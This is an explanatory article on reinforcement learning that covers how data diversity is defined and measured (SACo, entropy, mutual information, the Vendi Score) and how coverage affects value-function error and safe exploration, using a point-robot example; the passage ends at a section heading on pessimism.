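# How training data diversity affects generalisation and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

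## What do diversity, value functions and safe sets mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. The agent adjusts its behaviour to make its total reward over time as large as possible. Its training data are records of behaviour, which may be its own, a human demonstrator's or another program's. Diversity here means how varied those data are. In situations that the data barely cover, the agent may predict rewards poorly, and an agent that has to avoid damage may misjudge where it can safely go.

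### A robot, a block and a goal

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) uses a simulated task that is simple enough to illustrate most of the terms. A point robot must drive around a block to reach a goal without touching the block. The robot's *state* is its situation at any moment, described here by two coordinates, x and y. Its *action* is a choice of velocity. The goal is a small disc around a target point. The robot receives a reward of 0 for a step that ends inside the disc and −1 for every other step, so a robot that arrives on its fortieth step scores −39 in total, and a quicker route scores higher.

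A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A *transition* is one recorded step: the state, the action taken, the reward (and any safety cost), and the next state. In one transition, the robot might start at (2, 5), move right, receive a reward of −1 and arrive at (3, 5) without touching anything. An *episode* is a run from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of steps in it.

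The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty ten steps away weighs about a third as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, which Quessy and colleagues chose, it weighs about nine tenths as much.

### Value functions and the Bellman update

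A reward applies to a single step, while a *value function* accounts for everything that follows from a state. V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. The related function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent with an accurate Q for the best possible policy needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest value.

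The agent has to estimate these values from transitions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, set out the recursive relationship that makes this possible, the Bellman equation. In its simplest form as a learning rule, the agent takes a transition (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state, and changes its estimate as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

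The update adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves.

The rule spreads information about the goal backwards along recorded transitions, one step at a time. If γ is 0.9 and the robot stays at the goal once it gets there, the best action one step from the goal has a value of 0. Two steps away, the value is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Three steps away it is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and four steps away it is −2.71.

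The update can therefore correct an estimate directly only where there is a transition to learn from. Levine and colleagues note that repeating the Bellman calculation for a fixed policy converges on that policy's true value function, but this is guaranteed only if the calculation covers every state and action. Real datasets seldom contain them all. Most current systems store the value function in a neural network, which estimates the missing values by extrapolating from the recorded states and actions, sometimes badly. The difference between the learned value function and the true one is the *value error*.

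### Where the data come from

The *behaviour policy* is the rule used to choose actions when the data was recorded. It may be quite different from the policy the agent is learning. It could be a person steering the robot by hand, a fixed program that follows waypoints, or an earlier, less skilled version of the agent.

In *online learning*, the agent keeps collecting new data by acting while it learns. Many online agents store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and draw their training examples from it. Because the policy keeps changing, the buffer holds transitions from many policies, which *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls "a mixture of historical behavior policies". The point robot's buffer would hold transitions from both its early wandering and its later, more direct runs.

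In *offline learning* the dataset is fixed, and the agent does not act until training is over. This suits tasks where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but it prevents the agent from correcting its estimates by trying actions during training. For example, every recorded run might pass to the left of the block, while the agent's value estimate for the right-hand side is far too high. An offline agent will keep using that estimate because it cannot try the right-hand side and discover the error, as an online agent would.

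Safe learners often combine offline and online training. Quessy and colleagues first train their agent offline on demonstrations (recorded runs of the task), then continue training it online, adding each new transition to the stored demonstrations.

### Constraints and safe exploration

Nothing in the robot's reward refers to the block. To bring safety in, a designer marks certain states as unsafe, and entry into one of them is a *constraint violation*. The standard framework is the *constrained decision process*, a task in which the agent must maximise reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give it in this form, here with a single cost c and limit d:

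$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is no more than d. If the cost is 1 on entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the constraint in effect limits the probability of failure. The expected total cost equals that probability when an episode ends at the first violation and costs are not discounted. Quessy and colleagues define the robot's problem through violation probability, so a limit of 0.05 would allow the robot to hit the block in one run out of twenty on average. Some applications need a stricter rule that holds at every step, such as a cap on the torque in a robot's joint, because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware.

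Kushwaha and colleagues object to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision, because the designer has to tune its size carefully and a badly chosen penalty can lead to a policy that breaks the constraint. For example, if clipping a corner of the block saved the robot twelve steps and the penalty was ten, clipping the corner would be the better policy. Many algorithms do use a penalty internally, but they raise it while the cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below.

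A constraint on the finished policy does not protect the robot while it is still learning. *Safe exploration* is the problem of trying unfamiliar actions during training while keeping violations rare. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) describes a conflict between learning a new skill, which requires a wide range of behaviour, and safety, which requires the agent to restrict itself. This is hard because the agent usually starts without knowing which states are dangerous or which actions lead to them, so it has to learn which actions are harmful without taking many of them.

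Harm can also come well after the action that caused it. In one version of Quessy and colleagues' task, the robot controls its acceleration instead of its velocity. If it is heading fast towards the block, a collision may become unavoidable several steps before contact. The agent therefore cannot learn enough from a record of the collision alone and needs some way of tracing the danger back to earlier states.

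One response is to confine exploration to a *safe set*, which the agent learns from earlier data. The term has two meanings. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a *task-completion safe set*, which contains the states from which the agent has previously reached its goal, or a learned approximation of them. The rationale is that an agent in such a state can stay safe by finishing the task as it did before. Thananjeyan and colleagues use a *risk-based safe set*, which contains the state-action pairs whose predicted probability of a later constraint violation is below a threshold. An empty corner of the robot's arena that no successful run has crossed would fall outside an exact task-completion safe set, but moving slowly there could easily qualify as low-risk.

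### Three senses of diversity

Researchers use "diverse data" for at least three things, and a dataset can have one without the others.

Diversity in *transitions* is variety among single recorded steps. The robot's data are diverse in this sense if they include many positions and many velocities at each position. A robot driving at random soon collects such data, but a controller that follows the same waypoints every time does not, however often it runs. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts a policy as exploratory if it is likely to generate many different transitions. It notes that this also depends on the surroundings, since a policy that never opens doors will explore several rooms if the doors are open but only one if they are shut. *Coverage* is a related term for how much of the relevant range of states and actions the data contain. Varied data can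 still have a gap in coverage, such as a passage the robot needs to use.

Diversity in *behaviours* is variety among whole ways of acting. Passing the block on the left, passing it on the right and driving straight into it are three different behaviours. A thousand jittery runs down the left-hand side contain many distinct transitions but only one behaviour. Some agents can produce several behaviours, called *skills*, from a single policy, using an extra input to select among them. Quessy and colleagues trained a version of the robot with four skills.

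Whether two behaviours count as different is partly a matter of judgement. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats demonstrations that take different paths as real differences in strategy, but treats variation in speed along a similar path as noise. The paper's robot model performed 15% better with a method that removed the variation in speed.

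Diversity in *environments* is variety among the tasks or surroundings in which the agent trains. The block might be larger or nearer the wall, or the goal might move. A family of related tasks, with one drawn at the start of each episode, is called a *contextual Markov decision process* (CMDP). Many papers also use CMDP for "constrained Markov decision process", which is an unrelated idea. A *reachable state* is one that some sequence of actions could bring about in the training tasks. More varied actions let the agent visit more of the reachable states, but only new environments add to them. If the block is always central in training, the agent can't produce a transition with the block near the wall, however it drives.

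These differences matter in practice, although the clearest comparisons come from imitation learning, where a robot copies demonstrated actions without using a reward. *EgoVerse* (2026), a collection of first-person video of people doing manual tasks, includes controlled experiments with 16 demonstrators and 16 scenes for each task. Adding scenes improved generalisation most reliably. Adding demonstrators also helped with folding clothes, where eight consistently beat four, but it helped less reliably with placing a cup on a saucer. The number of demonstrators is only a rough measure of behavioural diversity, since two people may well fold a shirt the same way.

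### Diversity, quantity and quality

Running the robot's waypoint controller for another hundred episodes doubles the data but adds almost nothing new. An experiment therefore has to hold the size of the dataset fixed to separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity. Shi and colleagues did this with three training sets, each a tenth of a large collection of robot trajectories. They trained a model on each set, fine-tuned it on the same four tasks, and scored it out of 1. The average score was 0.33 for the model trained on a limited range of scenes, 0.36 for the one trained on the tasks most relevant to the test, and 0.46 for the one trained on a sample from every task. The broad sample scored highest even though 59.2% of its episodes involved the skills that the test required, compared with 71.1% in the set of relevant tasks.

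Training on more data can even give worse results. In *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) selected subsets of robot demonstrations for their variety. Training on the subset led to a higher success rate than training on the full dataset on three of four tasks with a real arm. They suggest that the extra demonstrations were redundant and added noise. They also note that the field has no widely accepted measure of diversity for robot data.

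Quality, meaning how well the recorded behaviour performs the task, is separate from diversity. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares datasets of equal size from different behaviour policies. Random policies produced varied data with low returns, and expert policies produced high returns from a narrow range of states and actions. Diversity and quality often change together, which makes some well-known results hard to interpret. In a 2021 experiment that *HubEgo-100K* (2026) recounts, 300 demonstrations from six operators led to a lower success rate than 200 from one experienced operator. The six varied in both proficiency and style, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether variety or weak demonstrations did the harm. The later *EgoVerse* result on folding clothes suggests that having more people is not harmful in itself.

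Sirigiri and colleagues add density to the list, meaning enough examples close to each behaviour for the agent to learn it reliably. A single run past the right-hand side of the block makes the robot's data more diverse, but one run is not much to learn from. Return is also an incomplete measure of data quality for a safe learner. A run that ends against the block has a low return, but Quessy and colleagues deliberately include such runs alongside successful ones because the agent needs them to learn where the block is.

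## How can the diversity of a dataset be measured?

A measure of diversity can depend on how many different things a dataset contains, how evenly the data are spread over them, and how far apart they are. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, call these variety, balance and disparity. They tested 21 measures on text and simulated data, and none responded to only one of the three. Measures used in reinforcement learning also combine them, in different proportions, so two measures can rank the same pair of datasets in opposite orders.

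Some researchers use simpler proxies for diversity. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (Monier, Kmec and colleagues, 2020) lists several, including the distribution of rewards, the distribution of episode lengths and the randomness of the behaviour policy's choices. Randomness is a poor guide to what the data contain, because a random policy tries every action only in the states it reaches, and an obstacle such as a steep hill can keep it in a small region.

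### Entropy of the state-action distribution

Let ρ(s, a) be the probability that a step recorded under the behaviour policy has state s and action a. This distribution is the policy's *occupancy*, and its Shannon entropy is the *occupancy entropy*:

$$H(\rho) = -\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,\log \rho(s,a)$$

The entropy is 0 if the policy always produces the same pair. If the policy spreads its steps evenly over N pairs, the entropy is log N, the maximum for that number of pairs. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it is measured in pairs. A value of 50 means the data are as varied as a dataset of 50 equally common pairs.

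A transition also includes the reward and the next state. Schweighofer and colleagues, in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start from the entropy of whole transitions. The probability of a transition is ρ(s, a) times the probability of the outcome, p(r, s′ | s, a). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the transition entropy splits into two parts:

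$$H(s,a,r,s') = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, H\big(p(r,s' \mid s,a)\big) + H(\rho)$$

The left-hand part is the average randomness of the environment's response to the pairs the policy visits. In a deterministic environment, each pair has one outcome, so this part is 0 and the transition entropy equals the occupancy entropy. In a random environment, the two can differ considerably. If the point robot's floor had an icy patch where it slid unpredictably, a policy could get a high transition entropy by circling on the ice while visiting little of the arena.

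Putting the observed frequencies from a finite dataset into the entropy formula underestimates the occupancy entropy by roughly (K − 1)/2N on average, where K is the number of pairs the policy can visit and N is the number of transitions. With 400 such pairs and 1,000 transitions, the estimate is about 0.2 too low, which makes its exponential about 18% too small.

Entropy also treats any two distinct pairs as equally different, whether their positions are a millimetre apart or at opposite ends of the arena. Schweighofer and colleagues considered a definition based on the distance between transitions but chose entropy because the right distance measure is hard to determine in advance.

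### SACo and TQ

For their experiments Schweighofer and colleagues used a simple count. If u(D) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in dataset D, *state-action coverage* (SACo) is

$$\text{SACo}(D) = \frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})}$$

The reference dataset comes from the same task and is the same size as the dataset being measured. It consists of replay data, meaning everything an online agent recorded while learning, on the assumption that this would be the most varied dataset available. The exponential of a dataset's estimated entropy can never exceed its number of distinct state-action pairs.

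The assumption about replay data did not always hold. In LavaGap, a small grid world with lava to avoid, a random policy produced 1,842 distinct pairs in one run and the replay dataset had 1,368, which gives the random data a SACo of 1.35. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the random policy produced 3,315 distinct pairs in one run and the replay dataset had 13,740, a SACo of 0.24. The car leaves the valley only after long sequences of the same action, which random choices rarely produce.

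*Trajectory quality* (TQ) is the companion measure. It is the average return of the dataset's trajectories, ḡ(D), on a scale set by two reference datasets:

$$\text{TQ}(D) = \frac{\bar g(D) - \bar g(D_{\min})}{\bar g(D_{\text{expert}}) - \bar g(D_{\min})}$$

Schweighofer and colleagues took the minimum return from a random policy and the expert return from the best policy found in online training, so a TQ of 0 means returns no better than random and a TQ of 1 means returns as good as the best policy's. TQ does not measure variety, and it did not correlate with SACo across their 150 datasets, so the two together describe a dataset better than either alone. They also describe it better than a label does, since one "expert" dataset for a Space Invaders game had an average return of 2.28, against 2.83 for random play, which put its TQ slightly below zero. Schweighofer and colleagues also trained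 offline agents on these datasets and examined how the agents' performance correlated with each measure.

SACo does not depend on how often each pair occurs. Suppose two datasets of 1,000 transitions each contain 100 distinct pairs, and the reference contains 400. In the first dataset, every pair appears 10 times. In the second, one pair appears 901 times and the other 99 appear once each. Both datasets have a SACo of 100/400, or 0.25.

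| | Even dataset | Lopsided dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct pairs | 100 | 100 |
| SACo | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 4.61 | 0.78 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 100 | about 2.2 |

The entropy of the lopsided dataset is −0.901 log 0.901 − 99 × 0.001 log 0.001, or about 0.778. By this measure, the dataset is only slightly more varied than one with two equally common pairs.

Both answers have merit. In a deterministic environment, a single copy of a transition shows everything about its outcome, which favours the count. But an agent that drew random batches of 128 examples from the lopsided dataset would get the dominant pair about 115 times per batch and would rarely train on any given one of the others. The Hill numbers, a family of measures from ecology, cover both cases. The Hill number of order q is (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), where pᵢ is the share of item i. Order 0 is the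 plain count (100 for the lopsided dataset), order 1, taken as a limit, is the exponential of the entropy (2.2), and order 2 gives still more weight to common items (1.2).

Entropy can be high even when a dataset covers little of the environment, because a random policy confined to a small region may still visit that region quite evenly. When Schweighofer and colleagues repeated their analysis with entropy in place of SACo, the scores of different datasets bunched together near 1, and random data scored much higher than before.

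### Similar returns, different coverage

Many papers describe a dataset only by its returns, but this can leave out differences that affect training. In *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024) selected 4,992 trajectories from each of two public datasets so that the returns matched. Both datasets were for the same task, a simulated battle in which a team of agents has to cooperate. Both selections had a mean return of 12.05 and a standard deviation of 4.36, and their histograms looked the same. The same offline algorithm, trained on each with ten random seeds, reached significantly different levels of performance.

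The two datasets differed greatly in *joint coverage*, which treats the actions of all the agents at one moment as a single combined action. One dataset scored 0.10 and the other 0.83, meaning that 90% of the pairs in the first were repeats of earlier pairs, compared with 17% in the second. Datasets with similar returns can therefore contain very different data. However, this comparison does not establish that coverage caused the gap in performance, because the datasets came from different research groups and may have differed in other ways.

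The original SACo divides the number of distinct pairs in a dataset by the number of distinct pairs in a reference dataset. Formanek and colleagues' version, Joint-SACo, instead divides by the total number of pairs in the same dataset, so both datasets in the worked example would score 0.10. The reference dataset also varies between papers. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline learning to factory scheduling, uses one generated by simple dispatching rules. SACo values from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

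### Nearest neighbours in continuous spaces

Counting works poorly when states are continuous, because exact repeats almost never occur. The point robot might pass through x = 2.0137 on one run and x = 2.0138 on the next, which count as two states. Nearly every transition is then distinct in both the dataset and the reference, so SACo is close to 1 whatever the robot did. Very large discrete spaces have the same problem. In another multi-agent task, Formanek and colleagues calculated joint coverage of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96 for datasets labelled good, medium and poor, although the mean returns fell from 18.32 to 6.88.

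One remedy is to divide each dimension into bins and count the occupied cells, as Schweighofer and colleagues did for a set of simulated robots. The count depends on the width of the bins. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten bins on each of 20 dimensions give 10²⁰ cells, so almost every transition again falls in its own cell.

Nearest-neighbour estimates of entropy do without bins. Suttle, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025), in *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the steps. For each recorded state xᵢ, find the distance Rₖ(xᵢ) to its k-th nearest neighbour among the n states in the dataset. A ball of that radius holds about k of the n states, so the density of data around xᵢ is roughly k/n divided by the volume of the ball. The average of the negative logarithm of this density estimates the entropy,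 and in d dimensions it simplifies to

$$\hat H = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log R_k(x_i) + C$$

where C depends only on n, k and d. States that crowd together have close neighbours and give a low score, while widely spaced states give a high one. The formula thus includes distance, which both SACo and ordinary occupancy entropy leave out.

Researchers mostly use the estimate as a reward to make an agent gather varied data. In *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021), an agent with no other task earns more reward for reaching a state far from its neighbours in a batch of past experience. The agent sees images, and distances between raw pixels mean little, so Liu and Abbeel train a neural network to compress each image into 15 numbers and measure distances between the compressed versions. The network learns to place two slightly altered copies of one image close together and different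 images apart. *CUDC* (2023) also compresses the action, which extends the estimate from states to state-action pairs.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

- It depends on units. Recording the robot's two coordinates in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every distance by 100 and adds 2 log 100, about 9.2, to the score. If the state also includes velocity, a change of units for position alone can alter which of two datasets comes out as more diverse.
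- Exact duplicates have a distance of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Liu and Abbeel add 1 inside the logarithm to prevent this.
- The theory assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a trajectory lie next to each other. For a slow robot the nearest neighbour of a state is often just the previous step, so the score may partly reflect speed.
- Accuracy declines as dimensions are added. The error bound that Suttle and colleagues prove for their generalised version contains the factor (k/n)^(2/d) when d is above 2. With k/n at one in a thousand, this factor is about 0.03 in four dimensions and 0.5 in twenty.

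Even with a perfect estimate, researchers must still choose which entropy to use. Suttle and colleagues argue that Shannon entropy is too restrictive because it gives only one ideal of coverage. Their *behavioural entropy* passes each probability through an adjustable weighting function, borrowed from economists' models of how people perceive risk. An agent that maximises it spreads thinly over a wide area or covers a smaller one densely, depending on how the function is set. Offline agents trained on behavioural-entropy datasets outperformed those trained on Shannon-entropy datasets on every task in their comparison, which suggests that the highest Shannon entropy is not always the best target for data collection.

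### Mutual information between skills and states

The measures so far describe diversity in transitions. For diversity in behaviours, a common choice is the *mutual information* between a skill Z and the state S, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill is running before observing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely skills, H(Z) is log 4, or about 1.39. If each skill visits a separate part of the arena, the state identifies the skill and the mutual information is also 1.39. If all four skills visit the same states equally often, the mutual information is 0.

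Calculating H(Z | S) exactly is usually impossible, so skill-discovery methods train a classifier q(z | s) to guess the skill from the state. As Liu and Abbeel explain, the classifier's average log-probability for the correct skill gives a lower bound:

$$I(S;Z) \ge H(Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s)\big]$$

If a classifier always gave the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the mutual information of the four skills would be at least 1.28 nats. A weak classifier gives a lower bound that may be far below the true value. The agent is rewarded when the classifier succeeds, so it learns skills that are easy to tell apart.

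Skills can be easy to tell apart even when they cover little of the environment. Four skills that each park the robot at a slightly different spot near the start can reach the maximum of 1.39, the same as four skills that cross the whole arena. Liu and Abbeel therefore criticise these methods for exploring too little. *ComSD* (2023) uses the other form of the equation and rewards H(S) directly, with a nearest-neighbour estimate, to encourage the agent to travel.

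Mutual information between skills and single states also misses differences in order. If the state contains only position, a skill that circles the block clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise can visit the same states, and the mutual information is then 0. The calculation also requires a skill label for every step, which is available when an agent runs its own skills but usually missing from human demonstrations.

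### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, offer a measure that works for any kind of item, including transitions, trajectories and skills. The user supplies a similarity function k, which equals 1 for an item compared with itself. (It must also be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that rules out negative eigenvalues.) For n items, the similarities form an n × n matrix K. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the *Vendi Score* is

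$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of species in a population. The score is the effective number of different items, which is 1 if all items are identical and n if no two have anything in common.

A dataset might contain three of the point robot's runs, two identical ones to the left of the block and one to the right. If left and right have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is about 1.89, which is below 2 because the runs are unevenly divided. If the user decides that left and right have a similarity of 0.5, perhaps because both runs end at the goal, the score for the same three runs drops to about 1.67.

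If similarity is 1 for identical state-action pairs and 0 for all others, the Vendi Score is the exponential of the entropy. It would be 100 for the even dataset in the earlier example and 2.2 for the lopsided one. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers, so the user can choose both what counts as similar and how much weight common items receive.

Unlike SACo, the score needs no reference dataset. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing it with a measure of quality, since a collection of useless items can be very diverse. The score can be slow to compute, because finding the eigenvalues for n items takes a number of steps proportional to n³. If each item is a list of d features and the similarity is an inner product, the number of steps falls to about d²n, which is manageable for large datasets when d is small.

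*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) applies the Vendi Score to skills. One experiment compared two sets of eight skills, with five trajectories per skill, and defined similarity as the overlap between the regions the trajectories covered. Untrained, random skills scored 2.646 out of a possible 8, while skills trained with mutual information scored 7.617.

Lintunen then used the score as the reward and varied the similarity function. When similarity depended on the direction of a skill's average position, the eight skills spread out at different angles. When it depended on the distance between the skills' distributions, the skills moved apart. When it depended on how widely each skill ranged, the agent learned some compact skills and some wide-ranging ones. VendiRL lets the user choose the similarity function, which Lintunen presents as its main strength, but a score of 7.6 out of 8 can't be interpreted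 unless that function is stated. The tests took place in a simple two-dimensional square with no external task, so they show that the method can produce different kinds of diversity but not which kind would help an agent later.

### The choice of features

SACo and occupancy entropy involve a similar but less visible choice about what counts as the same state. If the robot's recorded state omits velocity, a slow approach to the block and a fast one count as the same state-action pair, even though only the fast one may end in a collision. If the state includes a clock reading, almost every pair becomes distinct. Schweighofer and colleagues prove more generally that merging states or actions into broader categories, while keeping the task's rewards and dynamics intact, can lower the transition entropy or leave it unchanged but never raise it. A finer description of the same behaviour therefore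 tends to make it look more diverse.

Nearest-neighbour entropy, mutual information and the Vendi Score all depend on the features used in the distance, the classifier or the similarity function. When a neural network produces those features, the choice of network affects the result. Su and colleagues measured diversity of meaning in Wikipedia sentences using several networks. The average distance between pairs of sentences, a popular measure, was weak at detecting both variety and balance with one network, reasonable at both with another, and good at balance but weak at variety with a third. A network trained to represent writing style could not capture diversity of meaning at all. These results are for text and do not settle which measure is best for robot data, but a network that compresses camera images could also discard important details, such as a thin cable on the floor.

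### Coverage of the states that matter

Even with good features, all these measures summarise a dataset in one number, so they do not show which states it contains. Because SACo only compares counts of state-action pairs, two datasets with a SACo of 0.25 could have no pair in common, and one of them could lack every pair on the route to the goal.

Success or safety often depends on a small fraction of the states. Suppose 4 of the 400 state-action pairs in the reference dataset lie in a narrow gap that the robot must drive through. A dataset with the other 396 pairs has a SACo of 0.99 but no information about the gap. Dangerous states are especially easy to miss because a careful demonstrator avoids them. A thousand varied runs through the open half of the arena would score well on nearly any diversity measure but contain no data from beside the block.

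Some measures take account of where the data lie. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* adds *local support density*, which estimates how much data lies near the states a high-quality policy uses. Among its scheduling datasets, the one with the greatest local density had only about half as many distinct pairs as the random one. State-marginal matching compares the states visited with a target distribution chosen by the designer. Theorists use a concentrability coefficient, which is large when a dataset contains little about the states that matter to the best policy (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each of these measures requires some idea of which states are important, which a safe learner often lacks at the start, particularly for states that could harm it.

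## How does varied data change the value function an agent learns?

The Bellman update calculates each value from other estimated values, so a wrong estimate for an action missing from the data can spread to states that the data cover well. Varied transitions help mainly by correcting such estimates. How much variety an agent needs depends on its learning algorithm. Even with good coverage, value errors can remain large on long tasks.

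### Extrapolation error

Suppose that action a takes an agent from state s to state s′ with no reward. At s′ the agent can go left or right, but the data contain only "left", which is worth 2. The neural network still produces a value for "right", and its guess is 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 1, the Bellman update gives

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow 0 + 0.9 \times \max(2,\,10) = 9$$

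If "right" is really worth 0, the correct value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The estimate of 9 is five times that, even though the transition from s to s′ is in the data. An action that leads to s, also without reward, gets a value of at least 8.1, and an action one step earlier gets at least 7.29. This problem is called *extrapolation error*. The network estimates the wrong value for an action missing from the data, and the update passes the error back to actions that the data contain.

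Training longer on the same dataset does not help, because no transition in it contradicts the guess and an offline agent cannot go right to check. Adding one transition that shows "right" is worth 0 removes the error. The larger of the two values at s′ is then 2, so the value of a falls to 1.8. A dataset of expert runs would probably lack this transition, because going right is a mistake.

Overestimates do more damage than underestimates. If the network had estimated −10 for "right", the update would have used the value of "left" and the estimate would not have affected a. With many unrecorded actions, the update tends to select the most inflated estimate. If ten such actions are all worth 0 and the estimates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5.

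The resulting errors can be very large. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which applies the Bellman update with a neural network, on fixed datasets from an 8 × 8 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and the discount factor was 0.9, so no true value could exceed 10. The average value error was about 245,000 on the worst type of dataset, compared with 0.05 on a dataset spread evenly over all state-action pairs.

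### Concentrability and the bound on value error

A gap in the data matters more if the policy often enters it. The *concentrability coefficient* compares how often a policy π visits each state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the data, and takes the largest ratio:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

Here d^π is the share of the policy's steps that fall on the pair, with later steps counting for less, and d^D is the pair's share of the dataset. If a policy spends 10% of its steps on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 10. If the policy uses a pair that is missing from the dataset, the coefficient is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite for the best policy.

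Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how the coefficient limits the error in a policy's estimated return:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

J(π) is the policy's true expected return, and Ĵ(π) is the learned value function's estimate of that return. V_max is the largest possible return, n is the number of transitions, |F| is the number of value functions the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

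The proof uses the *Bellman error*, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation at a given state-action pair. Training makes this error small on average over the data, but the error in the policy's return equals the average Bellman error over the pairs the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Switching from the data average to the policy average can multiply the mean squared error by as much as C, so the bound contains the square root of C. If C quadruples, the bound doubles, and the learner needs four times as many transitions to return it to its original value.

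The same formula helps explain why varied data are useful when the best policy is unknown. Suppose a task has 400 state-action pairs. A dataset spread evenly over them keeps C at or below 400 for every policy, whereas with an uneven dataset C can exceed 400 for some policies. Santos and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a closely related coefficient. But if a good policy uses only 20 of the pairs, equally often, its C is (1/20)/(1/400) = 20 on the even dataset and 1 on data from the policy itself. The even dataset would need 20 times as many transitions to give the same bound for that policy.

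A large error is possible when the coefficient is high, but not certain, because a network may correctly estimate the values of pairs it has never seen. Jiang and Xie therefore describe less demanding measures of coverage. If the value function is a weighted sum of known features, the data need to vary only in the combinations of features that the policy encounters, and the bound can be finite even when C is infinite.

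Even when the data has good coverage, the error can be large. The error bound assumes that applying the Bellman update to any value function the learner can represent gives another that it can represent. Jiang and Xie point out that without this property, repeated updates can diverge even if the data is infinite and the learner can represent the correct value function.

Santos and colleagues used a four-state task to show that the proportions of the data matter in such cases. Their value function was too simple for the task and tied together the values of two unrelated state-action pairs. When the two pairs appeared about equally often, the agent learned the best action in both states where it had a choice. When one pair made up more than about 65% of the data for the two, the agent learned the wrong action in both states, even though every pair was still in the data.

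### Stitching

Coverage of state-action pairs is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie give the example of a task with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses at random. A policy that always takes the first action has a concentrability coefficient of 2, because it takes that action twice as often as the behaviour policy does. Importance sampling, an older method, reweights entire recorded trajectories by how likely the new policy is to produce them relative to the behaviour policy. Over 20 steps, the weight for a trajectory of only first actions is 2²⁰, more than a million, because random choices so rarely produce it.

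A value function can also combine parts of different trajectories, which researchers call *stitching*. One of the point robot's runs might go from the start to a corner of the block and then wander off. Another might begin elsewhere, pass the same corner and reach the goal. The Bellman update carries the value of the goal back to the corner along the second run, then from the corner to the start along the first, so the agent can learn a complete route from start to goal that neither run contains.

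The agent can stitch runs together only if they share a state, or pass through states so similar that the network gives them similar values. Two runs that pass the block on opposite sides make the behaviours in the data more diverse, but the agent cannot combine them if they have no such states in common.

### Pessimism and staying close to the data

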